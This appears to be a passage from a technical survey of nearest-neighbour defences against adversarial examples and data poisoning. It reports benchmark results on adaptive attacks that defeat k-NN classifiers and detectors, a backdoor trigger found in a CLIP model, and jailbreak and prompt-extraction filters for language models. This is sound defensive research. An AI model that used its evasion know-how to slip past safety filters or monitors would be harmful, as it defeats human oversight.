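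On MNIST, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors was 98.83% accurate on clean images and 88.91% accurate under Papernot and McDaniel's adaptive attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. The new attack reduced accuracy to 17.44% at the same budget and to zero at 0.3. With no fixed ℓ2 budget, the new attack fooled the classifier on every image, with an average ℓ2 perturbation of 2.16.

In the example Sitawarin and Wagner show, most of the attacked image's first-layer neighbours had the correct label, while almost all its last-layer neighbours had the wrong one. The method adds up the votes from all layers, so the attacker doesn't have to win at every layer. With four layers of 75 votes each, an attacker who loses every vote at the first layer can still win 225 to 75. Most of the ℓ∞ perturbations left the digit easy to recognise, so ambiguous images can't explain this failure.

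Rejecting inputs with low credibility catches many attacked images but lowers clean accuracy. Sitawarin and Wagner found that a credibility threshold of 0.1 reduced clean accuracy to 91.15%. Of the attacked images, 28% still passed at a perturbation budget of 0.2 and 43% at a budget of 0.3, even though the attack was not designed to achieve high credibility.

### Neighbours in adversarially trained networks

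If the encoder causes the fragility, the obvious remedy is to train it against attacks. Sitawarin and Wagner did this in their defence paper, applying k-NN with k = 75 to a single layer. On MNIST, k-NN on pixels was 94.57% accurate, and the average perturbation needed to fool it was 3.14. With features from a network trained against ℓ2 attacks, the accuracy was 97.26% and the average perturbation 3.04. The learned features seem to raise accuracy with almost no loss of robustness, though 1-NN on pixels is already about 97% accurate.

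The results on CIFAR-10 look even better for k-NN.

| Classifier | Clean | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ2, 1.0 | ℓ2, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.99% | 3.32% | 0.18% | 0.06% |
| k-NN on its features | 93.01% | 0.12% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Adversarially trained network | 80.45% | 68.47% | 49.24% | 27.05% |
| k-NN on its features | 79.45% | 74.47% | 63.70% | 51.51% |

At a budget of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, replacing the last layer of the adversarially trained network with k-NN appears to nearly double its robust accuracy, but part of this gain could come from a weaker attack on k-NN. The Carlini–Wagner attack used on the networks follows their gradients, while the attack used on k-NN only moves the input's features towards those of a fixed group of wrong-class images. A better attack later fooled plain k-NN with much smaller perturbations, as the fourth section describes.

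The MNIST experiments had already shown that a gradient attack can overstate robustness. A network trained against ℓ∞ attacks seemed very robust to the gradient attack when combined with k-NN. Sitawarin and Wagner then tried a slow attack that uses only the predicted labels. On the first hundred test images, it found perturbations with an average length of about 2.0, much smaller than those from the gradient attack.

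Wang, Chen and Hero (2021), in *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors*, combined an adversarially trained network with attacked copies of the training images. Their method, DAEkNN, takes one vote among the clean images and another among the attacked copies, and gives more weight to the set with the closer neighbours. If the attacked copies are at distance 1 and the clean images at distance 2, the vote among the copies gets a weight of 0.73. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. All three k-NN rows use the network's third and fourth blocks of layers.

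| Classifier | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN in an ordinary network | 91.78% | 0.06% |
| Adversarially trained network | 85.56% | 31.62% |
| k-NN in an adversarially trained network | 79.90% | 46.66% |
| DAEkNN | 78.44% | 50.48% |

DAEkNN is 13.3 points less accurate on clean images than k-NN in an ordinary network, and 7.1 points less accurate than the adversarially trained network on its own. Most of its robustness comes from the encoder, since the attacked copies add less than 4 points. The attack targeted the network's own output, not the neighbours, so the figures for k-NN under attack could be far too high. Even this attack reduced accuracy to 0.06% in the first row.

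The following year, three of the same researchers published a much stronger test. In *ASK*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) replace the vote with a smooth score. For each class, they find the image's k nearest training examples at a given layer and average their similarity to the image. They then apply an exponential to these averages, which sharpens the differences between classes, and take the correct class's share of the total as the score. The attack reduces this share through repeated gradient steps. The next table shows the accuracy of k-NN in an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under three attacks, again with a budget of 8/255.

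| Layers used | Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 attack | AdvKNN | ASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third block | 60.7% | 58.9% | 35.1% |
| Fourth block | 50.8% | 50.5% | 36.7% |
| Both | 54.9% | 54.1% | 41.0% |

Robust accuracy measured with the older attacks was 13 to 26 points too high. The attacker also doesn't need to know exactly which layers the classifier uses. An attack on both the third and fourth blocks left k-NN 38.6% accurate on the third block and 37.1% accurate on the fourth.

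The network alone was 31.65% accurate under an ordinary attack at this budget, so k-NN on both blocks added at most about 9 points of measured robustness. In the DAEkNN paper's nearly identical setup, k-NN lowered clean accuracy by almost 6 points. The trade-off is real but modest, and a stronger attack on the neighbours could shrink the robustness gain further.

Wang and colleagues also use this score as a defence, by adding a term to adversarial training that makes attacked images more similar, in the fourth block, to training examples of their own class. Under the ASK attack, the added term raised the accuracy of k-NN on both blocks from 41.0% to 45.9% on CIFAR-10, and from 34.5% to 35.8% on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It also raised the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network without k-NN from 31.65% to 40.36% under an ordinary attack. They report no appreciable loss of clean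 accuracy for the network.

The networks without the extra term were trained against budgets of 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on Imagenette but tested at 8/255, so their results don't show the best that adversarial training can do. The highest of these figures for k-NN, 45.9%, is close to the 44.04% that RobustBench lists for the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues. The most robust network on that leaderboard reaches 73.71% without a nearest-neighbour vote.

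## How do nearest neighbours help detect or reject attacked inputs?

A detector can also use nearest neighbours to test whether an input to a neural network resembles the training data. The network still supplies the label, so the low accuracy of nearest neighbours as classifiers matters less. Detectors of this kind catch nearly all the inputs produced by some attacks that target only the network. They do much worse against attackers who know about the detector, and a theorem suggests that this is hard to avoid.

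### Distances and labels

The simplest detector computes the average distance from an input to its k nearest training examples, usually in a network's feature space, and flags the input if the average exceeds a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of attacked inputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. If one clean image in a hundred has an average distance above 7, a threshold of 7 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. The detector would then catch an attacked image with an average distance of 8 but miss one at 6.5.

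Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. A detector with a high AUC can still have a low detection rate at the thresholds that matter in practice.

Another kind of detector checks whether the neighbours' labels agree with the network's answer. The credibility score of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, described in the previous section, is a similar test.

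### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a flat sheet of evenly spread examples, doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many neighbours, or 2², so the dimension is 2. In a solid block it takes in eight times as many, or 2³, so the dimension is 3. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate LID from the distances r₁, r₂, …, rₖ to the k nearest neighbours:

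LID = −1 / (average of log(rᵢ / rₖ)).

Suppose one input has neighbours at distances 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, and another has them at 0.7, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.9. The average distance is 0.8 in both cases, so the simplest detector can't tell the inputs apart. The estimated LID is about 1.3 for the first and about 8 for the second. (Four neighbours give only a rough estimate.)

Attacks tend to push an image off the low-dimensional surface of its class (see the third section). The nearest examples on that surface are then all about equally far from the image, which gives it a high LID. Ma and colleagues also expect the neighbours of an attacked image to come from the surfaces of several classes, which raises the estimate further.

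Their detector works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of 100 clean training images.
2. At each layer of the network, find the input's nearest neighbours in the batch (20 of them for MNIST and CIFAR-10) and estimate the LID. The CIFAR-10 network gives 26 estimates.
3. Feed the estimates to a logistic regression, which has learned from clean, noisy and attacked images how to weigh them.

On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUC was 98.94% for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 82.38% for a one-step attack. A detector trained only on one-step attacks still reached 93.32% on the Carlini–Wagner attack. Ma and colleagues then tested an adaptive attack designed to change the label while keeping the LID low. It failed on every image when the detector used all the layers.

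### What stronger attacks did to the detector

That failure reflects the weakness of the attack's search more than the strength of the detector. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that the adaptive attack followed the distances to the image's current neighbours, but those neighbours change as the attack alters the image. Attacks on k-NN face the same difficulty, as described in the fourth section.

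They used an attack that ignored the detector but continued until the network was very confident of the wrong label, so they didn't need to repair the search. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015, about half the usual one, this attack reduced the network's accuracy to 2%. The detector passed 97% of the attacked images as harmless, compared with 98% of the clean ones, so it could barely tell them apart.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, asked whether training the detector on confident attacks would fix this. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for the Carlini–Wagner attack. In each row, the detector was trained and tested on attacks with the same confidence setting.

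| Confidence setting | AUC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.05% | 89.17% |
| 10 | 93.87% | 65.35% |
| 20 | 83.24% | 43.18% |
| 40 | 82.87% | 40.38% |

Training on a mixture of confidence settings gave worse results, with detection rates below 45% for every attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The detector also performed poorly when the attacker prepared images on a different network. In the worst MNIST case, about 68% of the attacked images went undetected and were misclassified by the network.

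A year before LID was broken, Carlini and Wagner (2017) had bypassed ten other detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Many of these methods failed even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties researchers had thought typical of adversarial examples were not in fact typical of them.

### Detectors for vision-language models

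*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that match images with text, such as CLIP. It compares an image's features with those of a batch of clean images, using four scores that include LID and the average distance to the ten nearest. Under an attack on CLIP with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the average distance had an AUC of 99.65% on ImageNet. At a threshold that caught 95% of the attacked images, this score also flagged 1.62% of clean ones.

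These results depend on which features the attack targets. ALBEF, another of the models, merges image and text features in a later stage. When the attack targeted the merged features, the distance detector had an AUC of 51.92% on ImageNet, and when set to catch 95% of attacks, it also flagged 93.61% of clean images.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the detector and tries to keep its score low, but doesn't know which clean images the detector will use for comparison. The next table shows the AUC on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, before and after the attacker adapts to the detector.

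| Model | Average distance | LID |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, convolutional | 99.99% → 67.82% | 98.45% → 83.81% |
| CLIP, transformer | 100% → 61.16% | 99.37% → 31.56% |
| ALBEF | 99.75% → 51.38% | 94.99% → 71.78% |
| TCL | 96.10% → 51.27% | 90.88% → 77.15% |

They describe the detectors as still robust under this attack. That is hard to accept for the distance detector, which does little better than guessing on two of the four models. LID held up better, and on a second collection of photographs it stayed above 83% for the same attack. But for one model, LID detected attacks on the merged features better when the attacker knew about it (89.83%, up from 74.26%). An informed attacker can always fall back on the uninformed attack, so the informed one was probably not as strong as it could have been. (The detector's settings also differed between the two tests.)

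### Why detection is about as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that noticing that something is wrong with an input is not much easier than recovering its correct label. A classifier that may refuse inputs counts as robust on an image if it labels the clean image correctly and either refuses or correctly labels every perturbed version within a budget ε. Any such classifier can be turned into one that never refuses and is at least as robust at ε/2 as the original is at ε.

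The conversion runs the original classifier on a possibly perturbed input and keeps the label if the classifier returns one. If the classifier rejects the input, the conversion searches within ε/2 of it for an input that the classifier accepts, and uses that input's label. The search will succeed because the clean image is accepted and lies within ε/2 of the perturbed one. Any input the search finds is also within ε/2 of the perturbed image, so by the triangle inequality it is within ε of the clean image, where the original classifier gives no wrong labels.

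The search would take far too long in practice for a neural network, so this is useful for checking claims rather than building classifiers. A claim that a detector has 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 implies that a classifier with 90% at 4/255 exists, when the best known result without extra data was about 79%. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed, though none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough.

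### Refusing distant inputs

A nearest-neighbour classifier can reject any input whose closest stored example is more than a distance τ away. To get a wrong answer, an attacker must bring the input within τ of an example from a wrong class. If the nearest such example is at distance d1, the perturbation must have length at least d1 − τ. When τ is just above the distance to the nearest example of the correct class, this minimum is almost the whole neighbour margin, whereas ordinary 1-NN certifies only half the margin. The same factor of two appears in Tramèr's theorem.

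Suppose there are five test images, and an attacker can move each by up to 2 units.

| Image | Nearest correct example | Nearest wrong example |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 7 |
| D | 6.5 | 7 |
| E | 8 | 7 |

Without refusals, 1-NN labels four of the five clean images correctly, but half the margin exceeds 2 only for A and B, so its certified accuracy is 40%. With τ = 4.5, it answers A, B and C correctly and refuses D and E. The attacker can't bring any wrong example closer than 5, so no attack produces a wrong answer. Clean accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, while certified accuracy by Tramèr's definition rises from 40% to 60%. With τ = 2.5, the classifier answers only A, and both accuracies fall to 20%.

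The attacker can still cause refusals. Moving C by 2 units can put it 6 units away from its nearest correct example, so the classifier refuses to classify it. This matters if, for example, a person has to examine each refused image.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) study this rule in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*. Their attacker can move the feature vector any distance, but only along a line in a random direction (or within a random subspace). They allow any distance because a small change to an image can move its features a long way.

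A classifier that must assign every input to a class can't withstand this attacker, however well separated the classes are. In a ball so large that all the data lie close to its centre, at least one class occupies no more than half of the volume. A random direction from an image of that class therefore leads into a region assigned to another class about half the time or more, and the attacker can move the image as far as necessary.

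With refusals, the attacker's line has to pass within τ of a wrong example, which is unlikely in many dimensions. If the example is 10 units away and τ = 1, a random line passes close enough 6.4% of the time in a plane and 0.5% of the time in three dimensions. For n feature dimensions and m training examples, the chance of a wrong answer is at most about

m × (cτ / r)ⁿ⁻¹,

where r is the distance to the nearest wrong example and c is a constant. The bound is useful only if τ is well below r. Balcan and colleagues also show that refusals of clean inputs are rare if the training examples cover each class densely enough.

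They tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with 512 features from contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to place related images close together and others far apart. Images count as related if they share a label in the supervised version, and only if they are altered copies of the same image in the self-supervised version. Before classifying, the method deletes every training example within distance σ of an example from another class. The table shows the results for τ = 2 as shares of all test images.

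| Features | σ | Wrong, clean | Wrong, attacked | Refused, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0 | 5.7% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
| Supervised | 1.8 | 5.6% | 22.0% | 0.1% |
| Supervised | 2.0 | 4.1% | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Self-supervised | 0 | 14.3% | 26.2% | 28.7% |
| Self-supervised | 1.8 | 10.0% | 17.7% | 29.9% |
| Self-supervised | 2.0 | 2.1% | 3.1% | 49.9% |

A linear classifier on the same features was wrong on every attacked image, because moving far enough in almost any direction crosses a flat boundary. In the third row, at most 3.3% + 4.8% = 8.1% of images fail by Tramèr's definition, so robust accuracy is at least 91.9%. Self-supervised features give a similar error rate only when half of the clean images are rejected.

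These figures don't apply to attacks on pixels, where the attacker chooses the direction. As the previous section described, small pixel perturbations almost completely defeated k-NN on an ordinary network's features. An attack that moves an input's features close to stored examples of a wrong class doesn't trigger a refusal, because the input has a near neighbour.

### Replacing an image with its neighbours

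Retrieval defences classify clean images similar to a suspicious input instead of rejecting it. *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* (Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) does this with banks of up to 50 billion web images. The system finds the 50 images in the bank whose features are closest to the input's and averages the network's stored predictions for them, giving more weight to neighbours for which one class clearly leads. The stored images need no labels, since the network provides the predictions.

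The table shows accuracy on ImageNet. The perturbations had an ℓ2 length of 6% of the image's length. The attacker didn't know about the defence, and prepared the images on either the network that the defence uses or a smaller one.

| Image bank | Clean | Attack on same network | Attack on smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| ImageNet, 1.3 million | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |
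| Flickr, 100 million | 61.3% | 30.9% | 39.5% |
| Selected by hashtag, 1 billion | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| Unselected, 50 billion | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |

Each doubling of the bank added about the same number of percentage points, a slow gain like the one in the fifth section. Choosing images with relevant hashtags added 1 to 4 points at equal bank size. The bank of 50 billion images did worse than the bank of one billion selected images, although it also had to use more compressed features. Features from earlier layers lost less accuracy under attack but were less accurate without one.

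Dubey and colleagues then tested attacks with access to both the network and the image bank. Their strongest attacks moved the image's features away from those of its original neighbours, and the defence kept only limited robustness. In further tests, the defender had a bank of 500 million images and the attacker had its own bank. Accuracy fell as the attacker's bank grew, and fell rapidly as the two banks shared more images. The defence still worked when there was little overlap.

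The defence therefore depends on the attacker not having the bank. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that it is insecure against an attacker with full access, including to the bank, but argue that few attackers could obtain the same hundreds of millions of images. The argument is weaker for a bank of public images, which an attacker can also collect.

In *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation*, Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana (2025) try to make the retrieval itself more stable. They briefly retrain a network for each query so that the query, with a small patch added, falls into an extra class. They then add the patch to each stored image and rank the images by how strongly the network assigns them to that class. Their guarantee that the neighbours stay the same resembles the Lipschitz certificate in the second section, but it assumes a fixed retrained network, and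 a perturbed query would change the retraining. The experiments tested noisy images but no adversarial attacks.

### Comparing prompts with stored attacks

Some filters for language models reverse the test and block a prompt if it is too close to a known attack. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, store 13,811 English attack prompts, many of them jailbreaks, which try to make a model ignore its safety rules. An encoder trained on many languages turns each prompt into a vector. The filter blocks a new prompt if its similarity to any stored prompt exceeds a threshold, so the filter needs no training of its own.

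The tests used English prompts and Russian, Chinese and Arabic translations. The table shows the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

| Test set | English | Translations |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attacks from the same source as the stored ones | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| Prompt attacks from another source | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful requests of many kinds | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
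| Aegis 2.0, varied unsafe content | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

The filter detects attacks well when they follow familiar templates, even in translation, but it misses most other unsafe prompts. Storing more attacks only partly helps, because every added example can also bring a harmless prompt over the threshold. On the first test set in English, at a looser threshold, using all the stored prompts instead of a quarter of them raised the detection rate from 94.8% to 98.1% and the false-alarm rate from 63.2% to 80.1%.

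Even a 1% false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, then out of a million prompts, a filter with the best detection rate in the table would catch 919 of the 1,000 attacks and block up to 9,990 harmless prompts, so about nine in ten blocked prompts would be harmless. A filter with the lowest detection rate would catch 33 attacks at the same false-alarm rate.

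Alanova and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt their prompts to the filter, so these detection rates are best read as upper limits against such attackers. They present the filter as a first line of defence that takes little compute. Other defences also use stored attacks as one stage among several. *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (2025) reduces each prompt to a short description of its strategy, then retrieves the five most similar stored attacks if any is similar enough. If none is, it classifies the prompt directly.

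Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, compared three open-source tools on 11,000 prompts that make a model reveal its hidden instructions and 1,000 harmless ones. Two of the tools, Vigil and Rebuff, search stored attacks for ones similar to the input. Gakh and Bahsi recommend Vigil where false alarms must be as rare as possible and Rebuff for average needs. Both tools combine the search with other checks, so the comparison doesn't show how much the search contributes.

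## How do nearest neighbours help against poisoned training data?

Poisoning corrupts the training data instead of the test input. The attacker inserts, removes or alters training examples so that the classifier mislabels certain inputs. Datasets collected from the web are vulnerable to this. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a finding that someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, by buying expired web domains that it links to.

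The k-NN vote is certifiably robust to a limited number of poisoned examples, and looking at neighbours can expose poisoned examples before another model trains on them.

### Counting votes

Suppose k = 51, and 40 of an input's neighbours vote "cat" while 11 vote "dog". An example that the attacker inserts either is too far from the input to matter or replaces the farthest neighbour. At worst, a "dog" replaces a "cat", which makes the vote 39 to 12. Each insertion therefore narrows the lead of 29 by at most two. After 14 insertions "cat" still wins by at least 26 to 25, but a fifteenth could reverse the result.

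Removing or altering an example also changes at most one place in the list. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, prove that if the leading label has sa votes and the runner-up has sb, the prediction survives any

⌈(sa − sb)/2⌉ − 1

poisoned examples, where the brackets mean rounding up. (If ties go to the leading label, an even lead certifies one more.)

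This certificate depends only on the number of poisoned examples, not on distances, and the attacker may insert any image with any label. 1-NN can resist test-time perturbations well, but it is useless against this attacker. Its lead is a single vote, so the formula gives zero, and one mislabelled copy of the input is enough to change the answer.

Certificates for neural networks are much harder to compute, because a single training example can affect every parameter. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) encodes the attack, the training and the final prediction in one optimisation problem. The method gives exact answers, but it was tested only on small models.

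The vote count assumes that k is fixed in advance, but people often choose k by testing several values on the training data, and poison can influence that choice. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) presents a tool that covers the choice of k as well as the vote. It first tries a quick, cautious proof that poison could not have changed the prediction. If that fails, it searches for a subset of the training data that would have led to a different prediction.

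### Voting within a radius

Jia and colleagues also certify radius nearest neighbours (rNN), in which every training example within a distance r of the input votes, and the same formula holds. If the attacker can only insert examples, rNN withstands more of them than the formula gives, because a new example doesn't push an old one out of the vote. With a vote of 40 to 11, for example, 28 insertions can't change the prediction.

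rNN also allows several test inputs to be certified together. Suppose rNN labels one input "cat" and another "dog", each with a lead of five votes over "frog", and the attacker can alter three training examples. The attacker can change either label alone by turning three supporting votes into votes for "frog". To change both labels, the attacker could place three "frog" examples near both inputs, which cuts each lead to two. The attacker would then also have to remove at least two "cat" examples and two "dog" examples, but can remove only three examples in all. At least one input keeps its label, so the certified accuracy for the pair is 50% instead of zero.

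This argument fails for k-NN, where one inserted example can push out a cat from one list and a dog from another.

### Comparison with many separate models

The main alternative, Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA; Levine and Feizi, 2020), also relies on a vote. It divides the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each, and takes the majority answer. An inserted example affects only one part and so only one vote. DPA certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST, but only nine on CIFAR-10. Bagging, another alternative, trains each model on a random sample of the data, so one poisoned example can corrupt several votes.

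Jia and colleagues compared these methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10, after adjusting them to have similar clean accuracy. They used k = 5,000 and ℓ1 distance, and replaced raw pixels with histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), a hand-designed summary of edge directions in each part of an image. With 1,000 poisoned examples on MNIST (1.7% of the training set), rNN's certified accuracy was 22.9 points higher than bagging's and 40.8 points higher than DPA's.

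DPA used 2,500 parts, and altering an example can corrupt two votes, because the altered version may land in a different part. An attacker who alters 1,000 examples can therefore corrupt 2,000 of the 2,500 votes, so DPA can't certify any predictions. Since DPA's certified accuracy is zero, the gaps to it imply certified accuracies of about 41% for rNN and 18% for bagging. Certifying inputs together contributed 15.1 points to the rNN figure, about two thirds of its lead over bagging.

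Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, report that k-NN and rNN tolerate much more poison than DPA only when the required clean accuracy is low. They argue that the advantage comes from how few examples the method needs. They conjecture that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to be accurate, no defence with N training examples can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If a task needs 500 examples, a defence with 50,000 could tolerate on the order of 100 poisoned ones. They reason that once poison is more common than that, a sample large enough to learn from will usually contain some.

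They prove the conjecture only for a few idealised problems, but an experiment supports their explanation of the k-NN results. When they used rNN on HOG features as the model within each part, DPA became about as robust as k-NN and rNN. Better data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) also roughly doubled the number of poisoned examples that ordinary DPA tolerated on CIFAR-10, at similar accuracy.

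Partition methods have continued to improve. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates by using each training example in several models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) certifies partition ensembles against corrupted labels by using knowledge of the networks' internals.

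### Why features matter

Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so k-NN on the raw pixels of CIFAR-10 could never certify more than about a third of test images. Poor features also reduce the winning label's lead over the runner-up. With k = 5,000, withstanding 500 poisoned examples takes a lead of about 1,000 votes. If 20% of the neighbours have the winning label and 14% have the next, the lead is 300 votes, enough to withstand 149 poisoned examples. If better features raised these shares to 80% and 5%, the lead would be 3,750 votes, enough to withstand 1,874.

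Jia and colleagues raised the certified accuracy of k-NN on CIFAR-10 by 43.0 points at 500 poisoned examples by using pretrained CLIP features instead of HOG. But other methods can use CLIP too, and k-NN then loses its lead, at least when labelled examples are scarce. In *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers that had to distinguish five classes, given ten labelled images of each.

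Two of the methods they tested use distances instead of a vote. *FCert* (2024) sorts the distances from the input to the examples of each class, drops the few largest and few smallest, averages the rest, and picks the class with the lowest average. Suppose the distances to five cats are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and to five dogs 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. After dropping one from each end, the averages are 3 and 8. By altering one example in each class, an attacker can raise the cat average to at most 4 and lower the dog average to at least 7, so "cat" still wins. LeFCert, Lai and colleagues' own method, also compares the image with a written description of each class.

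The table shows clean accuracy, then certified accuracy when three of the 50 labelled images are poisoned.

| Method | CIFAR-FS | tieredImageNet | CUB200-2011 (birds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 80% / 48% | 82% / 56% | 86% / 46% |
| DPA | 88% / 60% | 88% / 66% | 94% / 66% |
| FCert | 88% / 72% | 92% / 70% | 96% / 66% |
| LeFCert | 98% / 96% | 98% / 92% | 96% / 84% |

Each percentage is based on only 50 test images, so a 12-point gap is six images, but k-NN came last on all three datasets. LeFCert has an advantage over the others because the attacker in this test can't change the descriptions. None of the four methods certified anything against five poisoned images. k-NN couldn't because the correct label can have at most ten votes, and five changes can remove a lead of ten.

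### What the certificates assume

All these certificates assume that the encoder is clean. An attacker who controls the encoder can move a test image's features wherever they like, and the vote counts would not reveal it. Jia and colleagues avoided pretrained features in their main comparison for this reason.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found what looks like an accidental backdoor in a publicly released CLIP model. A backdoor is a learned response to a particular pattern, called a trigger. In CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, they noticed 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. They then reconstructed a trigger from the released model, which had been trained on a larger collection of the same kind. When they added this trigger to ImageNet test images, the model gave the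 associated answer 98.92% of the time.

The certificates also don't cover perturbations of the test input. They therefore protect against a backdoor only if the trigger has no effect without poisoned training data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes. The trigger Jia and colleagues used, a white square in the corner of each image, hardly affected k-NN trained on clean data. But a perturbation designed to fool k-NN can do so without any poisoning.

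### Removing examples that disagree with their neighbours

Neighbours can also help to clean a training set for another model. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) considers attacks in which every poisoned image has a correct label. For example, to make a network mistake one particular aeroplane for a frog, the attacker slightly alters some frog pictures so that their features resemble the aeroplane's, though they still look like frogs to a person. A network that trains on these pictures moves its decision boundary to classify them as frogs, and it then classifies the aeroplane as a frog too.

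The defence finds each training image's k nearest neighbours in feature space and drops the image if its label isn't the most common one among them. For example, it drops a poisoned image labelled "frog" if most of its neighbours are labelled "aeroplane". The method resembles the pruning in the third section, but it is meant to protect training rather than to resist perturbed inputs.

Peri and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against two attacks. Feature collision moves the poisoned images as close as possible to the target in feature space, while convex polytope places them around the target. The table compares the method with one that removes the images farthest from the average of their class.

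| Attack | Defence | Poisons removed | Clean images lost | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Neighbours, k = 5,000 | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 100% |
| Feature collision | Distance from average | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 50% |
| Convex polytope | Neighbours, k = 50 | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 100% |
| Convex polytope | Distance from average | 509 of 510 | 9.1% | 99% |

The neighbour method fails under several conditions:

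- If k is too small, poisoned images can outvote the clean ones around them. A k of more than twice the number of poisons prevents them from forming a majority. Since the defender doesn't know that number, Peri and colleagues recommend a k of one to two times the number of images per class. Much larger values remove too many clean images.
- If the target's class has less than about 70% as many images as the others, it may not have enough neighbours to outvote the poison. Duplicating its images solves this.
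- If the poisoned images don't lie among the target's class in feature space, their neighbours have the same label as they do and the method can't detect them.

The last condition seems to explain much weaker results in a later test by Han and colleagues. They put 500 poisoned images into CIFAR-10 and limited how much each pixel value could change. They used feature collision and two other attacks. Bullseye polytope is a stronger relative of convex polytope, and gradient matching designs images that affect training much as the mislabelled target would. The table shows the neighbour method's average results over 20 trials.

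| Attack | Pixel limit | Poisons found | Clean images removed | Attack success without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 8/255 | 34 | 187 | 15% → 0% |
| Feature collision | 22/255 | 115 | 188 | 35% → 10% |
| Bullseye polytope | 8/255 | 65 | 187 | 100% → 20% |
| Bullseye polytope | 22/255 | 219 | 187 | 95% → 10% |
| Gradient matching | 8/255 | 19 | 186 | 75% → 10% |
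| Gradient matching | 22/255 | 56 | 186 | 100% → 5% |

The method found more poisons when the attacker could change the images more, probably because larger changes move an image farther from its own class. It found the fewest under gradient matching, which doesn't need to bring the images close to the target.

Attack success fell surprisingly far, given that most of the poison remained. These attacks may need most of their images to stay in the training set, but the comparison may also be unfair. Under gradient matching at 8/255, clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.7%, although the defence removed only about 205 of 50,000 images. Removing so few shouldn't lower accuracy by five points, so the networks with and without the defence probably differed in some other way, which could also have weakened the attack.

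### Comparing examples with known poisons

Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, checks whether a training image is closer to known poisons than to known clean images. In the standard setting, an expert has confirmed two poisoned images and 20 clean ones, two from each class. SAGE compares every other training image with these 22, giving more weight to those with more similar features, and removes the image if the two poisons have at least half the total weight. The features come from an encoder trained on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset.

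In the same tests, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average and removed 769 to 995 images in total, at most 2% of the data. Attack success fell to between 0% and 5%. SAGE did less well on Tiny ImageNet, where it found 126 of 250 poisons, and against four backdoor attacks, which still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time.

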